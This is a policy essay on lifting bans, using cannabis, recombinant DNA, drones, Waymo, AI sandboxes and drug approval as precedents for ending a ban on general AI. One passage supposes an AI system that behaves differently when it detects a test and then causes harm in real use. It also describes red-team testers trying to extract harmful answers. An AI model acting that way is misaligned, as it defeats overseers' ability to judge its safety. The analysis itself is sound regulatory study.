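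Cannabis also shows the harm in testing for the wrong thing. Reproducible chemistry makes a plant more like a pharmaceutical but has little to do with whether the plant is dangerous enough to ban. A test for AI should measure the danger itself, and someone should check in advance that a safe system could pass it. That test could still be stricter than one for cannabis, because officials can always put cannabis back in Schedule I.

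Much of the evidence for relaxing the ban on cannabis came from places where the ban did not hold. States and other countries ran their own programs, so anyone could see roughly what happened. Reviewers of an effective AI ban would have no such evidence and would depend more on research the ban permitted. Approving only one supplier of models for that research would be a mistake for the same reasons that relying on the single farm in Mississippi was.

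AI companies would be much stronger petitioners than NORML was in 1972, so a delay of 50 years is less likely for AI. The events of April 2026 may be the more relevant warning. The administration wanted a quick result and found a clause that, in its view, let it skip the scientific review. If an AI law contained a similar clause, a president could use it to lift the ban before anyone had checked whether the danger had passed.

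## Waivers, pilots and sandboxes as steps out of a ban

A ban that works gives reviewers little evidence about whether it is still needed. Regulators can produce some of that evidence through graduated relaxation, lifting the restriction in steps that each depend on the results of the one before. They exempt a small, well-defined activity, monitor it, and widen the exemption if the results pass a test, preferably one written beforehand. If the results are bad, they withdraw the exemption.

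The exemption can take several forms. A waiver lets a particular applicant disregard a particular rule, usually on conditions. A pilot programme is a government trial to learn whether a wider change would work, so it should end in a decision about the general rule. A regulatory sandbox lets selected firms test products under supervision and relaxed rules for a limited time. Officials use these names loosely, and some schemes fit more than one.

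### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to splice DNA from one organism into another, usually a bacterium that would then copy it. Most used *E. coli*, which also lives in the human gut, and some worried that bacteria carrying genes from a tumour virus could escape and make people ill. In July 1974 a group led by Paul Berg of Stanford University published a letter asking colleagues to stop two types of experiment. According to *Trust in Science*, one type inserted genes for antibiotic resistance or bacterial toxins into DNA that copies itself, and the other inserted DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer.

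The pause was to last until an international conference had assessed the risks. Individual scientists organised the conference, as Imperiale and Casadevall noted in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (2025), and held it at Asilomar, California, in February 1975. The participants agreed that most of the work could resume under suitable containment. *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment* gives their two principles: scientists should build containment into the design of an experiment and match its strength to the estimated risk as closely as possible.

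In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these principles into guidelines for the research it funded. The guidelines set four levels of laboratory containment, from ordinary good practice to sealed facilities like those for the deadliest viruses. For some riskier experiments, scientists also had to use bacteria so weakened that no more than about one in 100 million could survive outside the laboratory. The guidelines still prohibited a few experiments, such as copying the genes for powerful toxins. NIH then loosened the rules several times.

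| Date | Step | Evidence behind it |
|---|---|---|
| July 1974 | Voluntary pause on two types of experiment | Plausible dangers, but no measurements |
| February 1975 | Most work may resume under containment | Expert judgment, with little new data |
| June 1976 | NIH guidelines with four containment levels | Expert judgment, and progress on weakened bacteria |
| December 1978 | Lower containment for many experiments; some exempt | Expert meetings in 1977 and 1978 concluded that the standard laboratory strain, K-12, could not become an epidemic germ, and that viral DNA inside it was no more dangerous than the virus |
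| January 1980 | Most work with K-12 allowed at the lowest level | Bacteria carrying the DNA of a mouse tumour virus proved far less infectious to mice than the virus itself |
| 1981–82 | Most work with K-12 and baker's yeast exempt; case-by-case review replaces the remaining prohibitions | Several more years of research with no known outbreak |

Many of the people judging the risk also wanted to do the research. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* describes how NIH and the European Molecular Biology Organization coordinated efforts to relax the American rules. The 1978 revision adopted most of the recommendations from a meeting of virologists at Ascot, England, and suggested that anyone who wanted special precautions should have to justify them. The historian Susan Wright argues that the reassuring consensus owed much to the scientists' wish to avoid legislation. But later evidence supported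 the scientists' view, and by 1982, according to *Governing Heritable Human Genome Editing*, laboratory work had proved generally safe.

Stepwise loosening suited this research unusually well. K-12 was much the same organism in 1980 as in 1974, so each year's experience counted towards the next decision. An AI model trained with more computing power, by contrast, is a new system that may have abilities its predecessor lacked. The biologists could also test directly for the harm they feared by trying to infect mice in a sealed laboratory. As with the gain-of-function pause, officials could act without a vote in Congress, which would also have made each step easy to reverse.

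### Drones and driverless cars

American drone regulation moved from waivers to general rules. Under a 2012 law, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began exempting individual commercial operators in September 2014, starting with film companies. It had granted more than 5,000 exemptions by the time a general rule for small drones took effect in August 2016. That rule allowed daytime flights within the operator's sight, and operators could apply for waivers to do more. By the end of 2017, the FAA had granted more than a thousand waivers for night flights and had received no reports of accidents under them. Since April 2021, trained pilots have been able to fly drones with suitable lights at night without a waiver.

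California licenses driverless cars in stages. A company first tests them with a human driver on board, then without one, and finally applies to offer rides to the public. Alphabet's Waymo went through these stages and opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025.

A year later the state reversed that last step. From 11 November 2026 the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, after three of them entered a construction closure on Highway 101 and another apparently tried to get around a highway patrol traffic break. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) reported that similar incidents in May had already led to restrictions and corrective measures, which had evidently not worked. Waymo told Newsweek that the Highway 101 incidents involved no injuries or collisions (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*).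 The company also stopped its freeway rides in other states (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

The DMV acted before anyone was hurt, and it let Waymo keep carrying passengers on city streets. The restriction will last until Waymo shows that it has effectively corrected the problem, but the DMV did not say in its statement how it would judge this. The restriction also applies to Waymo's permit for driverless testing, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026), so the company cannot show that its fix works by running empty cars on California freeways. It may still be able to test there with a human driver, which requires a different permit.

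Regulators need to learn what went wrong before they can decide to withdraw an exemption. In October 2023 California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, a robotaxi company, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, and accused the company of withholding video of the dragging. An AI developer that had waited years for an exemption would have a similar reason to hide a bad result, because disclosing it could end the exemption.

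A regulator can also take a car off the road within hours. It could order an AI company to switch off a model running on the company's own computers almost as quickly, but withdrawing the exemption would not recover any copies that someone had already made of the model's files.

### Sandboxes and waivers for AI

No country has banned general AI, so existing AI sandboxes relax ordinary rules. They provide experience with applications, supervision and reporting, but not with deciding whether a banned kind of AI has become safe.

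The European Union's AI Act requires each member state to set up at least one sandbox or join a shared one. Companies develop and test AI systems there for a limited time under a plan agreed with the regulator. If they follow the regulator's guidance in good faith, they do not face fines for breaking the Act, though they remain liable for any damage to other people. They can also use records from the sandbox as evidence that a product complies.

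The EU has moved the deadline for member states to set up AI sandboxes from 2 August 2026 to 2 August 2027, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025). The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* (2026) reports that only one of the 27 member states had a working sandbox when negotiators agreed on the delay in May 2026. It was probably Spain's, which opened in 2025 with 12 high-risk systems. Marcelin's *AI regulatory sandboxes* (2026) reports that Spanish officials had already used the experience to write guidelines for other companies. The count of one depends on how "working" is defined, since the Future of Life Institute's *AI Regulatory Sandbox Approaches* (2025) also described Denmark's sandbox as operational.

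Marcelin warned that companies might choose the country with the least strict sandbox. The Brussels Times reported in *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026) that the member states had agreed on 4 December 2026 to common principles for sandboxes in all industries. These sandboxes can include temporary exemptions from specific legal requirements. The principles are unlikely to stop a country from using a lenient sandbox to attract companies, because they are a recommendation. *National Regulatory Sandboxes* (Divissenko, 2026) described the proposal for them as non-binding.

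The *SANDBOX Act* (2025), which Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, introduced in September 2025, would relax far more. It would let a company request a two-year waiver of federal regulations that affect an AI product. The agency responsible for each regulation would have 90 days to decide, with one possible 30-day extension. If the agency did not respond in time, the White House science office could presume that it consented. A company could appeal a refusal to that office, which could overrule the agency. The office could also request waivers itself and, as Kraus (2026) observed in *Ted Cruz Has a Detailed Plan to Loosen AI Regulations*, decide the appeals if those requests were refused.

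Companies would have to report harm to consumers within 72 hours. They could renew a waiver four times, for ten years in total, and the office would have to grant each renewal unless circumstances had materially changed or the company was breaking its agreement with the government. Before a renewal was due, the office could revoke a waiver only for a breach the company had failed to correct. A product that caused unexpected harm could therefore keep its waiver for up to two years if its maker had kept to the agreement. This might be tolerable for a rule about explaining loan decisions, but officials would need the power to immediately withdraw an exemption from a ban on general AI, and they should have to approve each extension on the evidence.

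The bill would allow waivers of regulations, including those that a statute requires an agency to write, but not of statutes themselves. A ban that Congress had written fully into law therefore could not be waived. But if Congress banned general AI and left an agency to set the computing threshold, a company might get around the ban by obtaining a waiver of the threshold.

Utah already has a smaller scheme. A 2024 law created an AI policy office that can relax state rules for a company, or reduce its penalties, for up to a year with one possible extension. In January 2026 the state announced an agreement with Doctronic, a start-up whose AI would renew prescriptions for common long-term conditions. Doctors would review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the AI could work alone. Unlike most of the other schemes, this one specified how much testing was required before the next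 step.

### Raising a computing limit in stages

A limit on the computing power used to train a model is easy to relax in steps, because officials can raise it by any amount. Finke's proposed agreement between China and NATO would work this way.

Better training methods make each step larger than it looks. Suppose officials multiply the limit on computing power by *s* after *k* years, while researchers cut the computing power needed for a given capability by a factor of *g* each year. The largest legal training run is then equivalent to one using *sg*ᵏ times the original limit with the original methods. With *g* = 3, the lowest estimate that Barnett cited, tripling the limit after two years has the effect of a 27-fold increase. Leaving the limit alone would still have the effect of a ninefold increase, so officials who wanted a tenfold step could raise it by only 11%. They would therefore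 have to estimate *g* under the cap before choosing how far to raise it.

A step out of a ban would need a condition that must be met first. One possible condition is a period without harmful incidents, but Finke considers this weak evidence, because models below the limit may be safe when larger ones are not. Someone who wanted to keep the limit could also cause incidents on purpose.

Another condition is that a model withstands testers whom officials pay to make it misbehave. Finke describes a test in which people spent 3,000 hours trying to get harmful answers from a system, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. A regulator that relied on the first result would have raised the limit too early.

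### What clean trials can prove

Suppose that a system completes *n* independent trials without an incident. If the chance of an incident in each trial is *p*, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that would make a clean record only 5% likely:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

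*p* ≈ 3/*n*

After 3,000 trials without an incident, the upper bound on the incident rate is about 0.1%. Utah's 250 reviewed prescriptions, if all were correct, would give a bound of 1.2% for that class of drug. One incident in *n* trials would raise the bound to about 4.7/*n*.

A rate of 0.1% could still be far too high, because a system that people used a million times a day might cause a thousand incidents daily. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take three million trials without an incident. Biologists could test on that scale and check whether fewer than one in 100 million of their weakened bacteria survived, because a millilitre of dense culture can hold a billion bacteria. An AI laboratory could also run millions of short automated tests, but not millions of realistic trials in which a model manages a company for a year.

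The trials also have to resemble the conditions that matter. If a driverless car completed 3,000 trips without a failure but only 30 of them passed a construction zone, the upper bound on its failure rate in construction zones would be about 10%. Trials of the same AI model also aren't fully independent. Every copy has the same flaws, so an unusual situation could make thousands of copies fail together.

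Rare catastrophes are the hardest to rule out. If each trial had a one in 10,000 chance of disaster, 3,000 trials would still have a 74% chance of finishing without one. A risk of that size would be unacceptable if the disaster could kill everyone, and nobody could safely run enough trials to measure it.

The calculation fails altogether for a system that behaves differently when it detects a test. Such a system could pass three million trials and then cause harm the first time someone used it for real work. Regulators could make tests harder to recognise, or count incidents in ordinary use instead, but a system waiting for a rare opportunity would look safe either way until it came. To justify a step towards superintelligence, regulators would need some understanding of why the system behaves as it does, as well as a clean record.

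### Privileged firms and endless pilots

A waiver is worth most to a company whose rivals do not have one. Large firms can get one more easily because they can afford lawyers and compliance staff. Critics cited by The Regulatory Review doubt that small firms will manage the EU's application process and continuing supervision, even though the sandboxes are free for them. Acceptance into a sandbox may also attract investors. The Future of Life Institute reported that firms that completed testing in Britain's financial technology sandbox received 6.6 times as much investment as their peers. Regulators may have picked the most promising firms, so the sandbox probably caused only part of that difference.

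An exemption from a ban on general AI could be worth far more, since its holder might be the only company legally able to build such systems. That company would have a reason to oppose a general rule that let in its rivals. The SANDBOX Act partly addresses this by requiring the White House science office to publish the terms of any waiver it obtains on its own application, and by letting anyone apply to use that waiver. But admitting every applicant would defeat the purpose of a small, closely monitored experiment with dangerous AI. Regulators could instead keep the number of holders low, make them share their safety results, and bar them from selling the system until there was a general rule.

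Officials can also keep running pilots without changing the general rule. In 2017 the American government started a three-year pilot programme for advanced drone operations, including flights beyond the operator's sight. It ended in October 2020, and the FAA immediately began a second programme with most of the same participants. The agency did not propose a general rule for such flights until August 2025. Meanwhile, companies had to keep applying for individual permission. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Unveils AI Policy Framework to Strengthen American AI Leadership* cites Utah's sandbox for new kinds of legal services as a forerunner of Cruz's bill. That sandbox opened in 2020 for two years, and the state's supreme court later extended it to seven.

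Officials who extend a pilot avoid both the complaints that ending it would bring and the responsibility for a general rule. Under the SANDBOX Act, the science office would have to send Congress a yearly list of regulations that companies had safely operated without. Congress could then repeal or amend those regulations by simple majorities on a fast timetable. As Kraus pointed out, the bill does nothing to favour amending a rule over repealing it, although self-driving cars, for example, probably need new standards rather than none. The fast timetable would also remove the need for 60 votes in the Senate, making it easier to lift a restriction too early.

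A law allowing pilots under an AI ban could set a date by which the regulator had to publish the results and decide whether to widen the exemption, repeat the trial or end it. If the regulator missed the date, the exemption would lapse and the ban would stay. The company running the pilot would have a strong reason to press for a decision, and officials could not widen the exemption by neglecting to review it.

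## Why officials are blamed more for lifting a ban than for keeping it

An official who extends a ban for another year rarely has to face anyone the extension hurt. Drug regulation shows why. American companies cannot sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it, so each approval lifts a ban on one drug. If an approved drug kills people, the victims can be identified, their families can testify before Congress, and a particular official signed the approval. If the FDA takes two extra years to approve a drug that works, some patients die of their disease in the meantime, and their families usually never learn that the drug would have saved them.

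In 1974 Alexander Schmidt, then head of the FDA, complained that he could not find a single case in which a congressional committee had investigated the agency for failing to approve a drug, while hearings criticising its approvals were too many to count.

People may prefer whatever arrangement already exists, they may judge harmful acts more harshly than harmful omissions, and politicians may fear blame more than they value credit. These three explanations are easy to confuse because they usually predict the same behaviour. However, the evidence for them differs in strength, and they do not all predict support for keeping a ban that is about to expire.

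### A preference for the current arrangement

For *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making* (1988), Samuelson and Zeckhauser gave 486 students, most of them in business school, a questionnaire of hypothetical decisions. Some students saw all the options as new, while others saw the same options with one described as the current arrangement. In one question, students had to divide a road safety budget between better cars and better highways. When all four splits were presented as new, 18% chose to spend 70% of the money on cars. When that split was described as the current one, 52% chose it.

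That was one of the larger shifts. Over the whole questionnaire, the results roughly fitted the line

*S* = 0.17 + 0.83*N*

where *N* is the share of people who choose an option when every option is new, and *S* is the share who choose it when it is the current arrangement. Two options that would otherwise split the vote evenly therefore end up at about 59 to 41. The advantage shrinks as an option becomes more popular, so one that 90% would have chosen anyway gains only about two points. If legislators behaved like these students, a ban on general AI that 39% of them would choose afresh could get half the votes once it was in force.

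Another question asked each student to act as a water commissioner during a drought. Students gave the town an average of 153,000 acre-feet when the previous commissioner had given it 100,000, 183,000 when the previous figure was 200,000, and 200,000 when it was 300,000. The old figure influenced their decisions, though on average they moved away from it. An official revising a limit on computing power might also start from the existing number, even if the people who chose it had been guessing.

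The students had no money at stake, and the samples for individual options were often small. Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the status quo bias*, repeated four of the questions with 311 Americans in one experiment and 316 in another. The effect reappeared in three of them and was strongest for the road safety budget, the only question about public policy. It mostly did not appear when people chose the colour of a car, perhaps because they knew what colour they liked and changing it cost nothing. Legislators with firm views on AI would probably be less affected than those who had hardly thought about it.

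### Harmful acts and harmful omissions

The best-known experiment on omissions dates from 1990 and is reprinted in Ritov and Baron (2000), *Reluctance to Vaccinate*. People imagined that flu would kill 10 in every 10,000 children, and that a vaccine would prevent the flu but could itself kill some children. They then gave the highest vaccine death rate at which they would still vaccinate their own child. Anyone who cared only about survival should have accepted up to nine deaths in 10,000. Baron and Ritov (1994), in *Reference points and omission bias*, recounted that most people's limits were well below that, and that the reluctant ones accepted about five on average. Some people would not tolerate any risk from the vaccine. Someone with a limit of five would refuse a vaccine that killed six, and so accept four more deaths in every 10,000 children.

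People became more reluctant to vaccinate when they heard that certain children were especially vulnerable to the vaccine, even though the overall risk was the same and no test could identify those children. Officials deciding on AI are in a similar position when they know that some systems may be dangerous but cannot tell which.

Connolly and Reb (2003), in *Omission Bias in Vaccination Decision*, challenged the finding. They asked 103 students and 192 other adults about a vaccine whose risks matched those of the disease, and a clear majority in both groups chose to vaccinate. They argued that the earlier questions, which made people trade off small probabilities, had misleadingly made them look reluctant. Participants mainly tried to avoid whichever choice they expected to regret, which for some was declining the vaccine. Jiménez, Mesoudi and Tehrani (2020), in *No evidence that omission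 and confirmation biases affect the perception and recall*, also found no bias. The 202 women in their study rated a child's symptoms as similarly severe whether the symptoms came from a vaccine or from the disease. But Jiménez and colleagues noted that answers to the earlier kind of question do predict whether parents vaccinate.

The evidence is better for judgments of other people's conduct. Jamison, Yay and Feldman (2020), in *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios*, repeated an older experiment with 313 Americans. In one story, a tennis player wants his opponent to eat a salad dressing that will make him ill before their match. Participants thought the player more immoral if he recommended the dressing than if he silently watched his opponent order it. The difference was moderate, at a little under half a standard deviation. *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions*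 (2022), a meta-analysis of 21 samples, found an average effect of 0.45 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.14 to 0.77. The effect was larger for blame and moral judgment than for people's own decisions, and there were some signs that journals had favoured positive results.

The public's judgment matters most to officials. In an experimental game in which one player could take another's money, players more often took it through inaction when a third person could punish them. Someone who saw no moral difference between acts and omissions could still choose the omission to avoid punishment.

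But the public may hold officials to a stricter standard than tennis players. In *Social Roles and the Moral Judgment of Acts and Omissions*, Haidt and Baron (1996) found that people judged harmful acts and omissions more alike when a person's role carried more responsibility for the victim. In those cases, people seemed to look more at the outcome. A minister with a legal duty to review an AI ban would therefore be less protected from blame for doing nothing than a legislator with no such duty.

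Under a sunset clause, the preference for inaction and the preference for the current arrangement favor different outcomes, because doing nothing ends the ban. In an earlier experiment that Baron and Ritov described, people tended to give up the current state when told that keeping it required action. Another researcher found some attachment to the current state even when every option required action, so both preferences probably exist. Legislators who would never vote to repeal an AI ban might still let it lapse, because no one would have to defend a recorded vote.

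### Politicians and blame

Weaver (1986), in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance*, argued that politicians care more about avoiding blame for unpopular actions than about getting credit for popular ones, because voters are more sensitive to losses than to gains. If a policy makes a thousand people slightly better off and ten people much worse off, the ten are the ones who will remember it at the next election. Weaver's argument was theoretical, and he did not estimate how much stronger the fear of blame is than the desire for credit.

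Some evidence suggests that public officials are blamed for failure more than they are credited for success. In a study reported in The Mandarin's *Politicians happy to blame public servants*, Nielsen and Moynihan showed elected officials data on how public services were performing. The data made them more willing to hold the managers responsible, but only when the results were poor. A manager who expects this has little to gain from a successful experiment. However, *Pass the Buck or the Buck Stops Here?*, by Miller and Reeves, found that the public thinks better of leaders who accept responsibility for a crisis than of those who deflect it. Politicians who deflect blame may therefore be wrong about how to limit the damage, though avoiding the crisis would still be better for them.

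Weaver listed several ways to avoid blame, and most would be available to an official who did not want to decide about an AI ban. A committee chair could keep repeal off the agenda, or pass the decision to a panel of experts. Politicians can also limit their own power to decide. Congress blocked nearly every major military base closure for about a decade, then in 1988 created a commission whose list of closures would take effect unless Congress rejected the whole list. Members could vote against the list, lose the vote, and still tell their voters that they had tried to stop the closures.

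An AI law that automatically ended a restriction after a favourable scientific finding would also shield officials from blame. It could help end a ban that no longer had a purpose, but nobody would be clearly responsible if the scientists were wrong.

### Sixty winners and sixty votes against

Voters can also block a change that would benefit most of them without making any psychological error. Raquel Fernandez and Dani Rodrik showed how in *Resistance to Reform* (1991). Suppose that 100 people vote on a reform. Forty know that they will gain. Of the other 60, 20 will gain and 40 will lose by the same amount, but none of them knows which group they are in. Call the amount 1. Each of the 60 then expects

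(1/3 × 1) + (2/3 × −1) = −1/3

so all 60 vote no, and the reform fails by 60 votes to 40. If it had passed, 60 people would have gained and 40 would have lost. Once everyone knew where they stood, the reform would have survived any attempt to repeal it by the same margin.

Voters reverse the opposite mistake, adopting a bad reform, once they see its results. Suppose that 40 people know they will lose one unit each from a different reform. Of the other 60, 40 will gain one unit and 20 will lose one, but none of them knows which group they are in. Each of the 60 expects to gain a third of a unit, so the reform passes. The 60 people who lose then vote to repeal it. Because bad reforms are reversed while some good ones are never tried, voting favours the existing arrangement on balance, even though everyone votes sensibly.

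The winners could offer to compensate the losers. In the first example, the winners gain 60 in total and the losers lose 40, so compensation could make everyone better off. But after the reform the winners would have a majority and could stop paying, so the uncertain voters have reason to distrust the offer.

Lifting a ban on general AI would create this kind of uncertainty. An accountant or a translator might get a more productive job or lose their current one, and could not easily tell which beforehand. Pilot programs would help if they showed some uncertain voters that they would gain, since the reform in the first example needs only 11 more votes. But the programs could also show other voters that they would lose. The self-correcting half of the argument is less reassuring for AI, because a later vote cannot reverse a catastrophe.

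### The dispute over the 1962 drug law

Until 1962, an application to sell a new drug in America took effect automatically after 60 days unless the FDA objected. In 1960 a new reviewer, Frances Kelsey, repeatedly found the application for thalidomide incomplete, which restarted the 60 days each time. The drug, already sold in Europe as a sedative, turned out to have caused severe birth defects in roughly 10,000 children worldwide, very few of them American. President Kennedy gave Kelsey a medal. Congress then ended automatic approval and required companies to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe.

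The economist Sam Peltzman's 1973 paper *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* was the first major estimate of what the new law had cost. The number of new drugs had fallen from more than 40 a year in the decade before the law to about 16 a year in the rest of the 1960s. Peltzman estimated the value of the missing drugs from what people had paid for new ones. After subtracting the money patients no longer wasted on drugs that did not work, he found a net loss equal to a 5% to 10% tax on prescription drugs.

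Critics attacked both parts of the calculation. Thomas McGuire, Richard Nelson and Thomas Spavins objected in 1975 that sales are a poor measure of a drug's value, because patients rely on doctors, who often could not tell which drugs worked. Peltzman had assumed that doctors would soon stop prescribing ineffective drugs, but when the FDA reviewed about 3,400 products approved between 1938 and 1962, it judged more than 1,000 of them ineffective.

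The fall in new drugs had other causes, since it began before the law passed. In 1978, Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Thomas compared America with Britain, which had looser rules. During the 1960s, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in America and threefold in Britain. The law therefore probably caused a substantial part of the decline, but Peltzman's figure is too high if the rest would have happened anyway.

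Critics of the FDA also used comparisons with Britain to show what Americans were missing. William Wardell, a pharmacologist who popularised the term "drug lag", found that many useful medicines reached British patients years earlier. He estimated that one heart drug, practolol, could save 10,000 American lives a year. Practolol then turned out to damage some patients' eyes and abdominal linings, and its maker withdrew it from general use. Wardell was right that drugs of this type save lives after heart attacks, but the FDA's caution about practolol looks sensible in hindsight.

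### The AIDS protests

AIDS patients made the harm from delays in drug approval visible. They were mostly young, knew they would probably die within a few years, and could name the experimental drugs they wanted. Unlike most people harmed by such delays, they could go on television and say who was making them wait. In October 1988, more than a thousand protesters surrounded the FDA's headquarters, and police arrested about 175 of them.

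The FDA had already begun to move faster. It approved AZT, the first AIDS drug, in March 1987, less than four months after receiving the application. In the main trial, 19 patients on a placebo had died, compared with one on AZT. After the protests the agency wrote new rules for life-threatening diseases, and from 1992 it could approve a drug on early signs of benefit, such as a change in blood counts, and require proof later. In 1996 it approved the AIDS drug indinavir in 42 days.

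Pressure on the FDA later shifted back toward caution. After Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks, Congress held hearings on why the FDA had not acted sooner, and in 2007 it gave the agency more power over drugs already on sale. Officials evidently respond to whichever victims can make themselves heard. This does not always make them too cautious. Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat calculated in 2019 that the FDA's usual standard of proof was too strict for deadly diseases such as pancreatic cancer and too lenient for some milder ones.

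### Blame for decisions about AI

An official's fear of blame can be added to the earlier rule for lifting a ban, under which the chance of danger must be below *b*/(*b* + *c*). Here *b* is the cost of a needless year and *c* the cost of lifting the ban too early. If the official feels blame for an early end *k* times as strongly as blame for delay, relative to the harm each one does, the threshold becomes

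*b*/(*b* + *kc*)

If ending a ban too early is as bad as keeping it for ten needless years, a *k* of 10 lowers the threshold from about 9% to about 1%. In the earlier example of scientific panels, an official with this *k* would require two favourable reviews instead of one.

This reluctance is a mistake only if the value of *c* is right. If everyone has underestimated the harm of lifting the ban too early, and it is as bad as 100 years of an unnecessary ban, then an official who keeps the ban for fear of blame makes the correct decision by accident. Drug regulators can withdraw a bad drug, so reluctance that was excessive at the FDA might be appropriate for an irreversible decision about superintelligence.

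Fear of blame does not reliably produce that caution, though. It works best against accidents that are quick, easy to trace and small enough that an inquiry can be held afterwards. If AI killed everyone, no voters would be left to blame the official who allowed it, and if the harm took 15 years to appear, that official would probably have retired. Fear of blame could therefore make a regulator too strict about a medical chatbot that might embarrass the agency and too lenient about a system that might cause human extinction.

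Rivalry between countries can also make lifting a ban safer for a politician than keeping it. In the 1960 election campaign, John F. Kennedy attacked the Eisenhower administration for letting the Soviet Union get ahead in long-range missiles. By late 1961, satellite photographs had shown that the Soviets had only a handful and that America was well ahead. The accusation had worked anyway, since few voters could check it. A president who kept an AI ban while China appeared to be advancing would be open to the same attack, and companies that had lost business to Chinese rivals would provide examples to support it.

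Officials could keep a global ban longest without blame, whether or not it was still needed. Under an American ban, voters could see foreign hospitals and companies using systems that were illegal at home, just as Wardell could point to medicines on sale in Britain. If every country observed the ban, people would see almost nothing of the benefits they were missing.

At present, most of these forces favour AI developers. General AI is legal and will stay legal if officials do nothing. Many people already use AI at work and would notice losing it. The same psychology that might keep a ban in place also makes it harder to pass one.

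Polls show that people worry more about weak regulation of AI than about strict regulation. In a Pew Research Center survey published in April 2025, 58% of American adults were more concerned that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI, and 21% that it would go too far. But people who want stricter rules now might still be angry at an official whose ban had delayed a cure for a relative's cancer. No major poll appears to have measured whether people would blame officials more for that delay or for an accident after they lifted a ban.

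## Whether enforcing agencies defend the rules they enforce

Lifting a ban exposes officials to blame for whatever happens next, and the people who enforce it may lose their jobs. Even so, agencies do not always defend the rules they enforce, despite the common belief that they do. The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) seems to fit that belief, since it refused for decades to relax the rules on cannabis, but in the 1970s the regulator of American airlines helped to dismantle its own controls, and it later closed on schedule. Scholars have three main theories of what agencies want, and each predicts different behavior from a regulator that enforces a ban on general AI.

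### Budgets, missions and reputations

The economist William Niskanen assumed in *Bureaucracy and Representative Government* (1971) that the head of an agency wants the largest possible budget. Legislators know how much they value the agency's work but not what it costs, so the agency can make them an all-or-nothing offer. Suppose that they value *Q* units of enforcement at *aQ* − *bQ*², and that each unit costs *c*. The best amount is where one more unit is worth exactly what it costs:

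*a* − 2*bQ* = *c*, so *Q* = (*a* − *c*)/2*b*

The agency asks for the most that legislators will accept before they would rather have no enforcement at all, which is where the total value equals the total cost:

*aQ* − *bQ*² = *cQ*, so *Q* = (*a* − *c*)/*b*

Under one theory, an agency gets 200 inspectors when 100 would be ideal, provided that legislators still see some value in the last few. An AI regulator would then defend whichever rules needed the most staff. These might not include a ban, because watching a few companies with giant data centers could take fewer people than licensing every advanced model.

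The evidence for Niskanen's assumption is weak. Ronald Johnson and Gary Libecap found in 1989 that an agency's growth had very little effect on the salaries of American federal employees. Some agency heads have also cut their own budgets, as Anne Gorsuch did at the Environmental Protection Agency after President Reagan appointed her in 1981. Niskanen later settled on the narrower claim that officials want money they can spend as they like.

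The political scientist James Q. Wilson argued in *Bureaucracy* (1989) that agency heads care more about autonomy than money, meaning a clear job that no rival shares and few outsiders interfere with. They may turn down money that comes with an unwelcome task. J. Edgar Hoover kept the FBI out of drug enforcement for decades, partly because he feared drug money would corrupt his agents. An AI regulator that valued autonomy would probably like a simple ban, which is easier to explain than a thousand licensing decisions, and would resist ending it in a way that split its work with other departments. But it might welcome the end of a ban that brought constant lawsuits. The theory can explain either choice unless someone works out beforehand which outcome gives the agency more autonomy.

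*Reputation and Power* (2010), by Daniel Carpenter, who led the study of drug-review deadlines, argues that concern for its standing with scientists, legislators and patients explains how the Food and Drug Administration behaves. Carpenter had found in 2002 that the agency approved drugs faster when the disease had well-funded patient groups and more press coverage. An AI regulator that cared most about scientists' respect would keep a ban while scientists thought the danger was real, but would find the ban embarrassing once they no longer did. A regulator whose standing depended on public trust in its caution might keep the ban for much longer.

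### Counting the agencies that ended

If agencies were good at protecting themselves, few would close, but counts of closures differ widely. Herbert Kaufman's *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976) found that of 175 American federal organisations that existed in 1923, only 27 had disappeared by 1973. Lewis's *The Politics of Agency Termination* (2002) found that of 426 agencies the government created from 1946 onwards, 251 had ended by the close of 1997. Lewis gives this as 62%, but 251 out of 426 is 59%, the figure in The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths*. *The Life and Death of Public Organizations* (Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen, 2010) followed 63 organisations from President Franklin Roosevelt's first term, of which 16 still existed in 2007.

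| Study | Organisations | Ended | Average risk of ending in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaufman | 175 that existed in 1923 | 27 (15%) by 1973 | 0.3% |
| Lewis | 426 created from 1946 to 1997 | 251 (59%) by 1997 | 3.9% |
| Boin and colleagues | 63 created from 1933 to 1936 | 47 (75%) by 2007 | 2.5% |

For the two later studies, the yearly risk is the number of endings divided by the total number of years the organisations existed. For Kaufman's study, it is the constant yearly rate at which 15% of organisations would end within 50 years.

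Much of the gap comes from how the researchers chose their agencies. Kaufman counted only agencies in the executive departments, and his count left out any agency that opened in 1933 and closed in 1943. He admitted that the selection strongly favoured continuity.

The rest is largely a matter of definition. Lewis counted an agency as ended if its name, its place in government and its functions had all changed, even if many of the staff stayed on. When Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995, for instance, it gave the remaining work to a new Surface Transportation Board. Some researchers count even a change of name as an ending, according to Kuipers, Yesilkagit and Carroll (2017), in *Organizational Demography*. Across the studies they reviewed, an average of 54% of organisations ended, or about 1.5% a year.

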